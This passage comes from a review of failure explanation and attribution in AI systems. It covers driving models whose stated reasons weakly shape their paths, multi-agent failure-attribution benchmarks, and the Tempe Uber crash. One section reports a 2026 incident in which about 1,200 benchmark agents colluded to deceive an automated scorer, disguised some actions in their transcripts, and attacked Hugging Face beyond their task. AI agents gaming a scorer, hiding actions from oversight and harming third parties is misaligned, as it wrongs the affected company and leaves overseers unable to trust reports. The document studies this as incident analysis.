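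They first recorded which side the path ended on in scenes where the written reason committed the car to going left or right. They then edited the reason, left the images unchanged, and measured how far the path moved on average. Because a model might react to any change of wording, they subtracted the movement caused by paraphrasing the reason. For comparison, they measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras.

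| Model and test scenes | Stated direction matched path | Movement after changing the decision (m) | Movement after deleting the reason (m) | Movement after blanking the cameras (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 2.37 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 | 0.26 | 0.67 | 2.58 |
| ORION, DriveLM | too few scenes | −0.02 | 0.18 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 3.24 |
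| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 | 0.64 | <0.01 | 3.28 |

The driving model AutoVLA gave reasons that matched its path in about 90 per cent of scenes, but rewriting the stated decision moved the path only about a tenth as much as blanking the cameras did. Removing the reason had a larger effect than changing its meaning. The reason and the path may agree because both follow from the same inputs, which include a driving instruction, so their agreement is weak evidence that the reason produced the path.

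The Alpamayo models show the opposite pattern. Changing the stated decision had a larger effect on their paths, but the stated direction matched the path in only about half the scenes, no better than chance. Part of the mismatch may come from how direction was measured. If a car nudges right within its lane on a road that bends left, its path can still end on the left.

Manalu and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is weakly coupled to the driving. Its effect is weak compared with that of blanking every camera, but that is an extreme change. For Alpamayo-1.5, changing the decision stated in the reasoning moved the end of the path by 2.1 metres on average, which could take a car out of its lane. These distances also don't show whether the car did what the new text said, because they measure how far the path moved but not in which direction.

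Manalu and colleagues also used image-editing software to remove the object that a model had given as its reason, then ran three of the models again. None of the new reasons treated the removed object as present, so the text does depend on the images. The paths, however, did not always match the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's explanation changed from nudging right around a truck to nudging left because of another vehicle, but its path stayed about the same.

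*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models more than 7,000 questions about which parts of a scene affected the car and what would happen if they changed. The models' scores barely correlated with the accuracy of their paths (−0.1). UniDrive-VLA had the most accurate paths but came seventh on the questions. With only 13 models, this comparison could easily miss a moderate relationship, and comparing models can't show whether one model's reasons affect its own driving.

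Chembu and colleagues also tried that more direct test in a single scene, giving Alpamayo-1.5 reasons that called for contradictory manoeuvres. Its path did not change. This seems to conflict with Manalu and colleagues' result for the same model, but theirs is an average over many scenes, so it is better evidence that the reasons have some effect. Chembu and colleagues' result shows that the reasons can have no effect in a particular scene.

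Training can make a model's stated reasons fit its actions better. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) found that models trained for the most accurate paths were among the most likely to give justifications that did not fit their actions. A version trained for consistency gave the most consistent reasons overall, but its path error was about 5 per cent higher. The extra error may be acceptable, but engineers should also edit the reasons and rerun the model to see whether its path changes, because training may only have taught it to describe its path better.

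### Monitoring reasons while a system runs

Engineers could also compare reasons with actions during a journey and intervene when they disagree. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) explains that this is difficult because the reason usually refers to the scene, as in "yield to the cyclist", while the path is a list of coordinates. A monitor must first work out where the cyclist is and which paths would count as yielding, which adds another component that can make mistakes. The monitor could detect a car that outputs "yield" and drives on, but not a plausible reason that accompanies the right manoeuvre without causing it.

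The same idea applies to language-model agents, whose developers may have a person or a second model read the chain of thought for signs of unwanted behaviour. Monitorability is how well this works, and it can differ between models. In September 2026, OpenAI reported reduced monitorability for GPT-6 Astra's reasoning. An engineer who replaces the language model inside an agent should therefore test the monitor again, even if the new model does the agent's task better and its reasoning is just as easy to read.

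## Benchmarks that trace failures to an agent and a step

When a group of language-model agents fails at a task, its developers need to know which agent to change. One agent's stated reasons are rarely enough to identify it, because the mistake may have begun several messages earlier with another agent. Failure attribution is the task of identifying the agent and the step responsible for a failed run. Developers usually do this by hand, reading logs that can exceed a hundred steps. Since 2025, researchers have built benchmarks to test whether language models can do it instead. Experts label the responsible agent and step in each failed run, and a model's score is usually the share of runs in which its answer matches theirs.

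### Two definitions of the decisive step

Suppose a group of agents has to find the year a bridge opened. At step 4 a search agent invents a year, at step 6 a verifier approves it, and at step 8 a writer puts it in the answer. Two of the main benchmarks would attribute the failure to different agents, even though the invented year clearly caused it.

The first definition comes from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if the run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Let $\tau^{(t)}$ be the run that would have followed if the agent at step $t$ had acted correctly and the later agents had responded accordingly. The decisive step is

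$$t^*=\min\{t: Z(\tau)=1 \text{ and } Z(\tau^{(t)})=0\},$$

and the responsible agent is the one that acted at that step. A correct search at step 4 would have saved the run, and so would a proper check at step 6. The rule picks the earlier of the two, so it blames the search agent.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, define the decisive step as the point where the run can no longer recover:

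$$t^*=\min\{t:\text{every feasible continuation after step } t \text{ fails}\}.$$

The run could still recover after step 4, because the verifier's job was to catch invented facts. The verifier missed this one at step 6, so the second benchmark's rule assigns the failure to the verifier. A method that named the search agent would be right on the first benchmark and wrong on the second.

An engineer would probably want to know about both agents, since a better search agent would invent fewer facts and a better verifier would catch errors from every source. The second rule is also hard to apply literally, because it is always possible that a later agent will notice the error by luck. Annotators therefore have to decide which agents should have caught it, and they can't determine that from the log unless someone has specified each agent's duties. Kästner and colleagues found the same gap in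 the captioning pipeline.

### Three ways of reading a log

Zhang and colleagues' dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems. An algorithm called CaptainAgent assembled 126 of these systems, each for a single question. The other is Magentic-One, a hand-designed team in which an orchestrator directs specialists such as a web browser and a file reader. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the runs and were unsure of 15 to 30 per cent of their labels before discussing them.

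Zhang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to find the labelled agent and step in three ways. In the all-at-once method, the model reads the whole log and answers. In the step-by-step method, it reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it flags as a mistake. In binary search, it decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then does the same with that half until one step remains. The table averages results with and without giving the model the correct answer to the original question.

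| Method | Agent, CaptainAgent runs (%) | Agent, Magentic-One runs (%) | Step, CaptainAgent runs (%) | Step, Magentic-One runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 52.7 | 54.3 | 13.0 | 4.4 |
| Step by step | 30.6 | 33.6 | 20.4 | 7.9 |
| Binary search | 37.1 | 44.0 | 20.3 | 6.9 |
| Random guess | 29.1 | 12.0 | 19.1 | 4.2 |

The paper's abstract reports that the best method identified the agent in 53.5 per cent of cases and the step in 14.2 per cent, but these averages come from two different methods. The first comes from reading the whole log at once, and the second from reading it step by step. Zhang and colleagues also combined the methods on the Magentic-One runs, using the whole log to identify the agent and then checking only that agent's steps. This raised step accuracy to 12.3 per cent but used almost nine times as much text as reading the log once.

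### What full traces add

A Who&When log contains what each agent wrote but not everything it received. If the verifier in the example approved the invented year, the log might not show whether the verifier had seen the search agent's source. If it hadn't, the fault might lie in how the system passes messages. Chen and colleagues estimate that for at least 21 per cent of Who&When's failures, developers could not reliably attribute the failure from such logs.

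The TraceElephant benchmark records each agent's inputs as well as its outputs, along with the system's design and code. It contains 220 failures, of which 85 come from CaptainAgent, 91 from Magentic-One and 44 from SWE-agent, which repairs software. SWE-agent is a single agent, so the benchmark treats its planning and tool-using functions as separate components. Three experts labelled the runs. Before discussion, their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

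The main results use GPT-4o, which is given the correct answer or the outcome of the software tests and can look up individual steps as it reads.

| Information available | Agent (%) | Step (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54 | 17 |
| Outputs and system description | 56 | 19 |
| Outputs and inputs | 57 | 23 |
| Full trace | 65.9 | 30.3 |
| Full trace and replay | 66.7 | 33.3 |

Full traces improve accuracy by up to 76 per cent, according to the abstract. This is a relative gain, from about 17 to 30 per cent, so the model still names the wrong step in about seven failures out of ten. Adding the system description alone gains 2 points and adding the inputs alone gains 6, but adding both gains 13, more than the two separate gains combined. Perhaps a model needs to know an agent's role before it can judge whether the agent handled its input properly. Engineers should therefore store both,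 which takes few resources compared with rerunning a system to recover missing inputs.

Replay adds less, identifying about six more of the 220 decisive steps. The model first proposes up to three suspected steps and guesses what each should have produced. The system then runs again with the input at the suspected step changed to steer the agent away from the mistake, and the model checks whether the next three steps improve. Without the correct answer, which developers often lack once a system is in use, step accuracy was 26.1 per cent from the trace alone and 27.6 per cent with replay.

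Chen and colleagues did not continue the replays to the end, partly because random variation accumulates in longer runs. They also found that many failures stem from the design of the whole system, so correcting one step may not save the run. This is a sensible reason to stop early, but it casts doubt on the labels, because if correcting the labelled step would not have saved the run, that step was not decisive by Zhang and colleagues' definition.

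### Longer runs and different systems

In the Magentic-One runs from Who&When, accuracy fell as logs grew longer. In runs of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods identified almost none of the labelled steps. Part of this decline is inevitable, since a random guess is right one time in ten in a 10-step run and one time in a hundred in a 100-step run. Agent accuracy fell less, which is expected when the number of agents stays the same.

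An approximate location may be enough for an engineer who will read that part of the log anyway. When Zhang and colleagues accepted any answer within five steps of the label, the all-at-once method's accuracy on these runs rose from 4.4 to 43.1 per cent. This is more useful for longer runs, because the accepted range of eleven steps is a tenth of a 110-step run but more than a third of a 30-step one.

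Average accuracy on TraceElephant was similar for all three systems, but for Magentic-One it depended heavily on when the error occurred. The model found 8 per cent of the decisive steps that occurred early in the run, 19 per cent of those in the middle and 52 per cent of those near the end. Accuracy for the other two systems was fairly stable throughout the run. Chen and colleagues suggest that Magentic-One's early planning errors become visible only after later steps fail. Automated attribution for this system was therefore least accurate when the cause was far from the visible failure, which is when an engineer most needs it.

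The best reading method also changed between benchmarks. Reading step by step found more of the decisive steps on Who&When, but on TraceElephant it found 16.7 per cent, while reading the whole trace at once found 28.1 per cent. For SWE-agent, reading step by step found only 6.8 per cent. Engineers should test a method on labelled failures from their own system before they rely on it.

Attribution errors in individual runs matter less to an engineer who wants to know which agent fails most often. In the Magentic-One runs from Who&When, all three methods attributed more failures to the web-browsing agent than to any other, as the experts did. This evidence comes from 58 failures of one system, but it suggests that attribution may help engineers decide what to improve even when it is unreliable for a single failure.

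### Newer models and simple rules

Newer models do much better on short runs. In *CatchBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Who&When's 126 CaptainAgent runs to eleven language models, using the all-at-once method. GPT-5.5 named the labelled step in 45.2 per cent of runs. In separate repeated tests, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45.2 and 50.0 per cent. These models still miss about half the labelled steps in runs of at most ten steps. The comparison leaves out the longer Magentic-One runs.

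In *FALAT* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 on its own found 38.8 per cent of the labelled steps in the CaptainAgent runs and 18.9 per cent in the Magentic-One runs. A method that follows dependencies between steps raised these figures to 46.0 and 29.1 per cent. Among smaller models, more parameters do not always improve accuracy. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) found that a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters did worse on the CaptainAgent runs than one with 0.5 billion.

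How good a score looks also depends on the estimate for random guessing. Zhang and colleagues put it at 19.1 per cent on the CaptainAgent runs, while Zhao and colleagues put it at 11.9 per cent on the same runs. GPT-4o, when it read each run all at once, did worse than chance by the first estimate and about as well as chance by the second.

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, propose a stricter comparison with rules that ignore the log's content. A rule that always names the first step is correct in 15.9 per cent of the CaptainAgent runs. A rule that always names the last step is correct in about 12 per cent of the Magentic-One runs, more than any of the three original methods achieved there. The best newer systems clearly beat both rules, so they must be using some information from the content.

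### When experts disagree about the cause

A low score may also mean that the label is wrong, or that a failure has several causes. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 of Who&When's labels and considered 14 uncertain. In nine of the 14 runs, the agents had made several separate attempts at the task, each with its own error. In five, the blame was hard to divide between agents. For example, an orchestrator told a web agent to click a button that didn't exist, and the web agent clicked an unrelated one instead of reporting the problem. In seven, Ma and colleagues found no clear error at the labelled step. Some runs had more than one of these problems. GPT-5 matched 53 per cent of the labels they considered certain but only 7 per cent of the uncertain ones, though both samples are small.

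*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents MP-Bench, a benchmark that does not limit each failure to a single label. Three experts independently read 289 logs from CaptainAgent and Magentic-One systems and marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2 per cent, two marked 27.8 per cent, and only one marked 56.1 per cent. The rate of disagreement, where one expert marked a step and another did not, reached about 60 per cent. Some of this disagreement reflects different views of how the agents should have worked. For example, an expert who expects the agents to search the web first will mark a step that writes code, while another may find it acceptable.

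The benchmark ranks steps by how many experts marked them. Each model reads a log three times, which produces a similar ranking, and the score measures how well the two rankings match. If $g_k$ is the number of experts who marked the step that the model puts in place $k$, the model's total is

$$\sum_k \frac{g_k}{\log_2(k+1)},$$

and dividing by the highest possible total gives a score between 0 and 1. Suppose three experts marked step 1, two marked step 3 and one marked step 2. The correct order gives 3 + 1.26 + 0.5 = 4.76. A model that puts step 2 first, then step 1, then step 3, gets 1 + 1.89 + 1 = 3.89, for a score of 0.82.

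Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.58 on the Magentic-One runs and 0.80 on the CaptainAgent runs, compared with 0.24 and 0.42 for random rankings. In and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks made models look weak because they assumed a single correct cause. But the comparison doesn't isolate that assumption, because the MP-Bench experiments also used newer models than the original Who&When experiments, combined three readings of each log, and changed the measure. Scores can also rise a long way under the old standard, as GPT-5.5 scored 45.2 per cent on Who&When. Researchers would have to score the same predictions on the same runs by both standards to separate these effects.

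The new measure is also more lenient. In the worked example, a model still scored 0.82 after ranking first a step that only one expert had marked. Partial credit is reasonable if that expert noticed a real cause that the others missed, but not if the expert was mistaken, and the ranking doesn't show which is the case. MP-Bench is therefore a better test of whether a model can produce a useful shortlist for an engineer. It is weaker evidence of what caused a failure than it looks, because disagreement among experts doesn't prove that there were several causes.

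One compromise is to keep a definite answer but let it have several parts. *ASCon* (2026) defines the correct answer as a set of faulty agents, each with its own faulty steps and types of error. In the bridge example, the set could include both the search agent's invention and the verifier's oversight. This removes the need to choose between them, but someone still has to decide which steps belong in the set.

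### Repairing the named step

Both definitions of a decisive step depend on what would have happened if an agent had acted differently, but the experts who labelled these runs inferred this from the logs. Automated methods usually do the same. In *Who Broke the System?* (2026), for example, a language model reads the log and estimates which correction would have reversed the outcome. A high score shows that the model agrees with the experts, but both may be making the same mistakes.

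A model can also score better just by being told the labelling rules. When Ma and colleagues numbered the steps in the log and reminded GPT-4o of the annotators' instructions, its step accuracy on Magentic-One runs rose from 6 to 24 per cent. Naagarajan and Streif saw a larger effect in runs where a single agent served airline customers. When they told a Mistral model that abandoned tasks were labelled at the point where the agent gave up, its accuracy rose from 41 to 85 per cent on one set of runs.

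In these customer-service runs, a program can check some of the labels. The benchmark specifies the correct changes to a database, so the program can test after each of the agent's changes whether the correct final state can still be reached. Only 66 of 596 failures (11.1 per cent) had a step that made that state unreachable. In most of the others, the agent stopped too early without doing lasting damage, and by convention the label marked the step where it gave up. Always choosing the last step was correct for 67 to 96 per cent of failures on three sets of runs, but did little better than chance on the failures with a verified decisive step.

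The share of failed runs with an irreversible mistake varied from 0 per cent for one agent serving airline customers to 87.4 per cent for another on telecom tasks. All the runs used a single agent, so the figures may not apply to groups of agents. They do show that a run can fail without an irreversible mistake, even if a benchmark requires every method to name one.

Planting a fault in a successful run gives researchers a known cause, but the edit itself can reveal where the fault is. Zhao and colleagues planted faults by changing which earlier step an agent's action depended on. A simple check for the irregularity this created found every planted fault, so they do not count scores on these runs as evidence that a method can find real faults.

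A more direct test is to repair the named step and let the system finish, as Nushi and colleagues did with the components of their captioning pipeline. Ma and colleagues' method, DoVer, splits a failed run into attempts and proposes a faulty step in each. It keeps everything before that step, rewrites the orchestrator's plan or its instructions to another agent, and reruns the system from there. Success supports the hypothesis that the step was at fault, while failure counts against it if the agents followed the new instruction.

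With Magentic-One, these repairs turned 18 per cent of failed attempts into successes on one set of tasks and 28 per cent on another. A different system, which solves mathematics problems, recovered in 49 per cent of cases. The reruns confirmed or refuted between 30 and 60 per cent of the hypotheses, depending on the tasks, and left the rest unresolved. One reason is that a better instruction can't give an agent an ability it lacks. If the web agent can't search within a page, the run may fail again even when DoVer has found the right step.

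Ma and colleagues also found that several different repairs could each make the same failed run succeed. This is stronger evidence against a single correct cause than disagreement among experts, because it comes from changing the system. But a successful repair doesn't prove that the original step was at fault. The new instruction may contain extra help, such as part of the solution. If runs vary randomly, a second attempt may also succeed without any repair. An engineer should therefore run both the repaired and unrepaired versions several times and compare how often each succeeds.

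To do this, the engineer needs a saved copy of everything the agents had access to at the chosen step, including web pages, files and earlier messages. Benchmark designers can save this in advance. After a real incident, the websites may have changed and the agents may have altered accounts or data that nobody can restore, so developers have to decide what to save before anything goes wrong.

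## Accident and incident investigations of deployed systems

Accident investigators have to work with whatever records the developers kept. On the night of 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, a test car that Uber had fitted with its own driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, adopted its final report 20 months later. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs almost second by second how errors in some of the car's components caused errors in others.

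### The last six seconds in Tempe

The system had much the same stages as the pipeline in the running example. The perception stage combined cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". The prediction stage forecast the object's path from its earlier positions and from the goal that objects with that label usually have, such as following their lane. The planner then steered and braked to avoid the forecast paths. This is what the system recorded about the woman:

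| Seconds before impact | Label | Forecast path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary | none |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary | none |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane | none |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between stationary and along the next lane | none |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary | none |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane | none |
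| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane | plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |

Whenever the pedestrian's label changed, the system stopped using her earlier positions, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that she was moving across the road. It assigned no goal to objects labelled "other" and predicted that they would stay where they were. When it labelled her a vehicle or bicycle for long enough to build a new position history, it predicted that she would follow the lane. If it had continuously labelled her a pedestrian, it could have predicted from her movement that she would cross, but it never labelled her that way.

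By the time the system detected the danger, it could not avoid the collision within its braking limits. Its maximum deceleration was 7 metres per second squared, and it could increase deceleration by only 5 metres per second squared each second. In such an emergency, it held back braking for one second to check for a false alarm and let the human operator take over, but it did not alert the operator when that second began. When the second ended, the system still could not avoid the collision, and its design did not allow hard braking just to soften an impact. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

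A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that the forecast mattered more than the delay. The car needed about 42 metres to stop within its braking limits, and it was about 50 metres from the point of impact when the label first changed to "bicycle", so a correct forecast at that moment would have let it stop without emergency braking. If the system had skipped the one-second delay but made the same forecast, the car would still have hit her at about 35 miles per hour, because braking could build up only slowly.

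### What the logs could not explain

The labels, times, forecasts and speeds came from the car's records. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber gave investigators a summary of the data and, at their request, a playback of the sensor information. The investigators used the sensor output to build the timeline.

Explaining the timeline also required knowledge of the design. The log shows the forecast resetting when the label changed, but an investigator needs to know the rule about earlier positions to predict that the same would happen with any other object. The log also shows a second without braking, but Uber supplied the reason, which was that it had feared false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The three members of the group responsible for the technical facts were an NTSB investigator, the chief of staff of Uber's self-driving division and a Volvo director. Outsiders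 with only the data would have had to infer the rules from the car's behaviour.

Investigators could reach both findings without an explanation method such as heat maps or attribution. The components exchanged readable labels and paths, and people had written the rules that mattered most. In a jointly trained system, an equivalent rule might exist only in the network's weights, and investigators would then need the kinds of intervention that researchers used on VAD and SparseDrive.

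The NTSB did not explain why the perception system labelled a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle, saying only that identifying objects is challenging for any such system. A post-hoc method might have helped explain the error, but the main safety lessons did not depend on knowing its cause. Any component that labels objects will sometimes be wrong, so later stages should not discard an object's past movement whenever its label changes.

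Uber also tested its repairs by running the recorded sensor data through software from September 2018. It reported that the new version labelled the woman a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, forecast her path correctly and began braking more than 4 seconds before the impact. But this version also kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, allowed for people crossing away from crosswalks, had no one-second delay and contained other changes, so the test cannot show which repair would have been enough. Keeping the woman's earlier positions may have made no difference in the rerun, since the new software labelled her correctly.

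Volvo ran a different simulation to test its own built-in emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The simulated car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and slowed to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real result might have been worse. A separate closed-course test with a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle also showed that the standard car could avoid the collision or slow down considerably.

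### Causes outside the car's software

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road, not a software fault, as the probable cause. She had been distracted by her phone. The contributing causes included Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak oversight of operators and its failure to guard against the inattention that comes from supervising automation. The NTSB traced all three to an inadequate safety culture at Uber. The pedestrian's decision to cross there and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing also contributed.

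Evidence for these causes came from interviews, company policies, phone records and a camera inside the car. Uber had no safety division, and in late 2017 it had reduced the crew of each test car from two operators to one. It trained operators to expect people to cross away from crosswalks, and its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, but the software could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing there. Even a faithful explanation of the driving system alone would have left all this out.

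The operator's account also needed checking, much as a language model's stated reasons do. She told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash. But the tablet had recorded no input from her for about 19 minutes, and phone records showed she had been streaming a television show.

### Reading the records of 1,200 agents

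Investigators in Tempe had to reconstruct a few seconds of one car's behaviour, but an incident in July 2026 involved so many agents that nobody could read everything they had written. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. It meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

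OpenAI invited three outside researchers to investigate, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work on OpenAI's premises. The researchers received the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each with the actions and full chain of thought from one agent's run. The transcripts were so long that the researchers gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI but took no payment.

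The investigators used AI classifiers to sort the messages by purpose and by project, which showed how activity changed from hour to hour. To measure the influence of one agent that coordinated much of the work, they chose 30 agents at random and traced where their assignments came from. Nine had received work that led back to the coordinator. With such a small sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 49 per cent.

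Access to OpenAI's staff and data changed the findings. The researchers first thought that a term used throughout the messages referred to a phase of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. For that visit, OpenAI had also given them a more complete set of transcripts, after the researchers noted gaps in the earlier set. As in Tempe, investigators relied partly on people who knew the system to read the records correctly.

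### Why the agents attacked

Early accounts held that the agents were looking for answers to the test, ExploitGym. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they had searched Hugging Face's datasets for these answers. In August, Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the attack seemed mainly intended to learn how the automated scorer worked.

The agents' reasoning started from a flaw in the benchmark, whose designers had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the secret codes that counted as answers. They did not submit the codes, because they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any code obtained by cheating. They therefore looked for a way to deceive the scorer, and thought records on Hugging Face might show how it worked. As far as the researchers know, OpenAI had never implemented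 the check the agents expected.

This account fits the agents' behaviour better than the earlier one, since agents that could already generate answers would have gained little by stealing them. By 10 July most messages on the board were about how to deceive the scorer. Activity in the attack also fell after it produced nothing that would help deceive the scorer, although many of the agents' runs ended at about the same time.

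Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in. Their chains of thought give reasons that their actions could not reveal. The agents recognised that joining was outside their task and unethical, but they expected it to help the shared project and were generally inclined to help other agents. These are only stated reasons. A more direct test would place similar agents in a sealed copy of the environment, tell half of them that the scorer never reads transcripts, and compare what the two groups do.

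The attack is also a poor fit for benchmarks that require identifying one responsible agent and one decisive step. Removing the agent that started the main board might have changed little, because agents had already created another board about five hours earlier. The coordinator sent only about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods, and other agents passed work on in turn. An investigator looking for a single culprit would miss the shared infrastructure that let the agents communicate and the impossible tasks that gave them a reason to cheat.

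### How far to trust the account

Wijk and colleagues call their answers preliminary. Their data lacked a small part of the agents' activity, and the message times they reconstructed contain some error. Their answers are also uncertain because they used AI agents for the analysis, and language models often misidentify the cause of a failure even in short logs.

The system under investigation had also altered some of the evidence. Agents tried to make their transcripts look legitimate to the scorer, and in about 7 per cent of the transcripts examined they succeeded in disguising some actions. All the cases the researchers found were small, but they would have missed any perfect disguise. The agents showed little sign of trying to alter their chains of thought, which gives some reason to trust those more.

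The terms of access limited the investigation too. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report and allowed at most thirty verbatim quotations from the chains of thought. Wijk and colleagues state that nothing important to their conclusions was removed, except where noted. They also acknowledge that they made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators, though they stand by their conclusions. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* argued that outside investigators should have the access and editorial independence of the NTSB. The NTSB also relied on Uber's data and staff, but it acts under a mandate from Congress and publishes its own findings.

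OpenAI examined the wider causes itself in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It says that an internal research model was mainly responsible and that the models were running with reduced safeguards. According to CyberScoop (2026), OpenAI found that the behaviour had emerged more than two months before the attack, and called it a failure of alignment as much as of security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. As in Tempe, part of the cause was how the developer supervised a system it was still testing.

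The *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also claims that the safeguards on OpenAI's released products would have detected the incident as unsafe. Like Uber's rerun, this is a developer's claim about what would have happened under different conditions. Wijk and colleagues did not check it because confirming the report was outside their scope.

None of this establishes why the models were willing to cheat on such a scale. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes what METR thinks a fuller inquiry should cover, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned remedies would address its causes. METR expects it could take weeks or months. The August investigation explains the agents' decisions by their beliefs and aims, but not how training produced those aims. The NTSB's investigation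 had a similar limit, since it explained what followed from the wrong labels but not how the perception system produced them.

### A recorder and an explainer for every component

Both investigations depended on records that engineers had designed for other purposes. Winikoff proposes designing systems to be explainable from the start. Each component would have its own "black box", which records the details needed to explain it, and its own explainer, which uses that record to answer questions. A single interface would pass each question to the right explainer and omit from the answer what the person already knows.

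One component's explanation could point to another component. If an investigator asked why the car in Tempe had not braked 2.6 seconds before impact, the planner's explanation would show that no forecast path crossed the car's own, and would point to the predictor. The predictor's explanation would show that the object had just been labelled a bicycle and had no history, and would point to perception. The investigator would need three questions to trace the failure to brake back to the label.

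This only works if the recorders save the right details. If the predictor's black box had kept the current label and path but not the discarded positions, its explainer could not have reported that the system had ever had evidence of her movement. Engineers therefore have to anticipate investigators' questions and save the details needed to answer them, in addition to any records the law requires. An explainer could fill some gaps by rerunning its component on altered inputs, but investigators would then need a working copy of the component.

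Questions about things that did not happen are especially hard to direct to the right explainer. The system could tag each action with the component that chose it, so that the interface can send questions about the action to that component's explainer. But braking that never occurred has no tag, because no component chose it. Winikoff suggests recording possible alternatives or letting explainers explore them with their components, and leaves the details to future research.

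Winikoff also asks how to make the recorders tamper-proof, for example with separate hardware or encryption. This matters because some agents have disguised their own actions. Winikoff presents the architecture as a proposal with open questions and reports no test of it. Engineers can add a component by adding another explainer, without changing the rest of the design, but this doesn't show whether the answers would remain accurate as references between components multiply. An unfaithful explainer could also send an investigator to the wrong component.

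### Components that check one another

Winikoff's design answers questions after the event, whereas the system in Gilpin's *Anomaly Detection Through Explanations* (2020) uses explanations while it runs. A "reasonableness monitor" around each subsystem checks its output against rules and common-sense knowledge, then gives a judgement with reasons in a symbolic language that all the subsystems share. If the judgements conflict, a synthesizer reconciles them according to a priority order that includes passenger safety. It produces a tree of arguments that a person can search to find what supports a conclusion or what would have changed it.

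In Tempe, a monitor might have flagged the labels as inconsistent, because one object can't be a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle within three seconds. The synthesizer could have combined this warning with sensor evidence that something was moving towards the car's lane, and given that evidence more weight than the uncertain label. The car might then have slowed down without identifying the object.

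Gilpin tested the architecture on a simulation based on the Tempe crash and on existing driving data into which she had inserted errors. To evaluate the monitors, she also collected ratings of 40 explanations in 100 user trials, but these ratings measure only plausibility. The work goes further than a proposal, but its system model is a simplified self-driving vehicle, and a designer who already knows how a crash happened can write rules that would catch it. Inserted errors may also be easier to detect than natural ones, as researchers found when they planted faults in the logs of language-model agents.

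A test on ordinary driving would also have to measure false alarms. Uber held back braking because it feared them, and a monitor that flags every change of label could make a car brake constantly. The monitors' explanations also cover only why an output is unreasonable, not how the component produced it. If the synthesizer controls the car, its tree of arguments is an intrinsic explanation of the final decision, but the networks that supplied the labels remain unexplained.

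*Accountability Layers* (2023) is a one-page statement of Gilpin's research aims and reports no new results. She distinguishes explanations that subsystems use to defend their outputs to one another from explanations of the whole system for people. She wants people to be able to correct wrong explanations, and hopes that such systems will anticipate failures instead of justifying them afterwards.

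### Few cases, chosen because they went wrong

Investigations give a detailed account of a complete system in real conditions, including the people and organisations around it, which most controlled tests do not. But investigators choose cases because something went wrong, so it is hard to tell whether a condition they find is unusual or common. Before the Tempe crash, Uber's system repeatedly changed its label for the woman the car hit. If labels changed just as often during thousands of uneventful trips, the changes alone would not predict accidents well, even though they contributed to this one. The NTSB counted 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode, but these offer little for comparison because another vehicle struck the test car in 33 of them.

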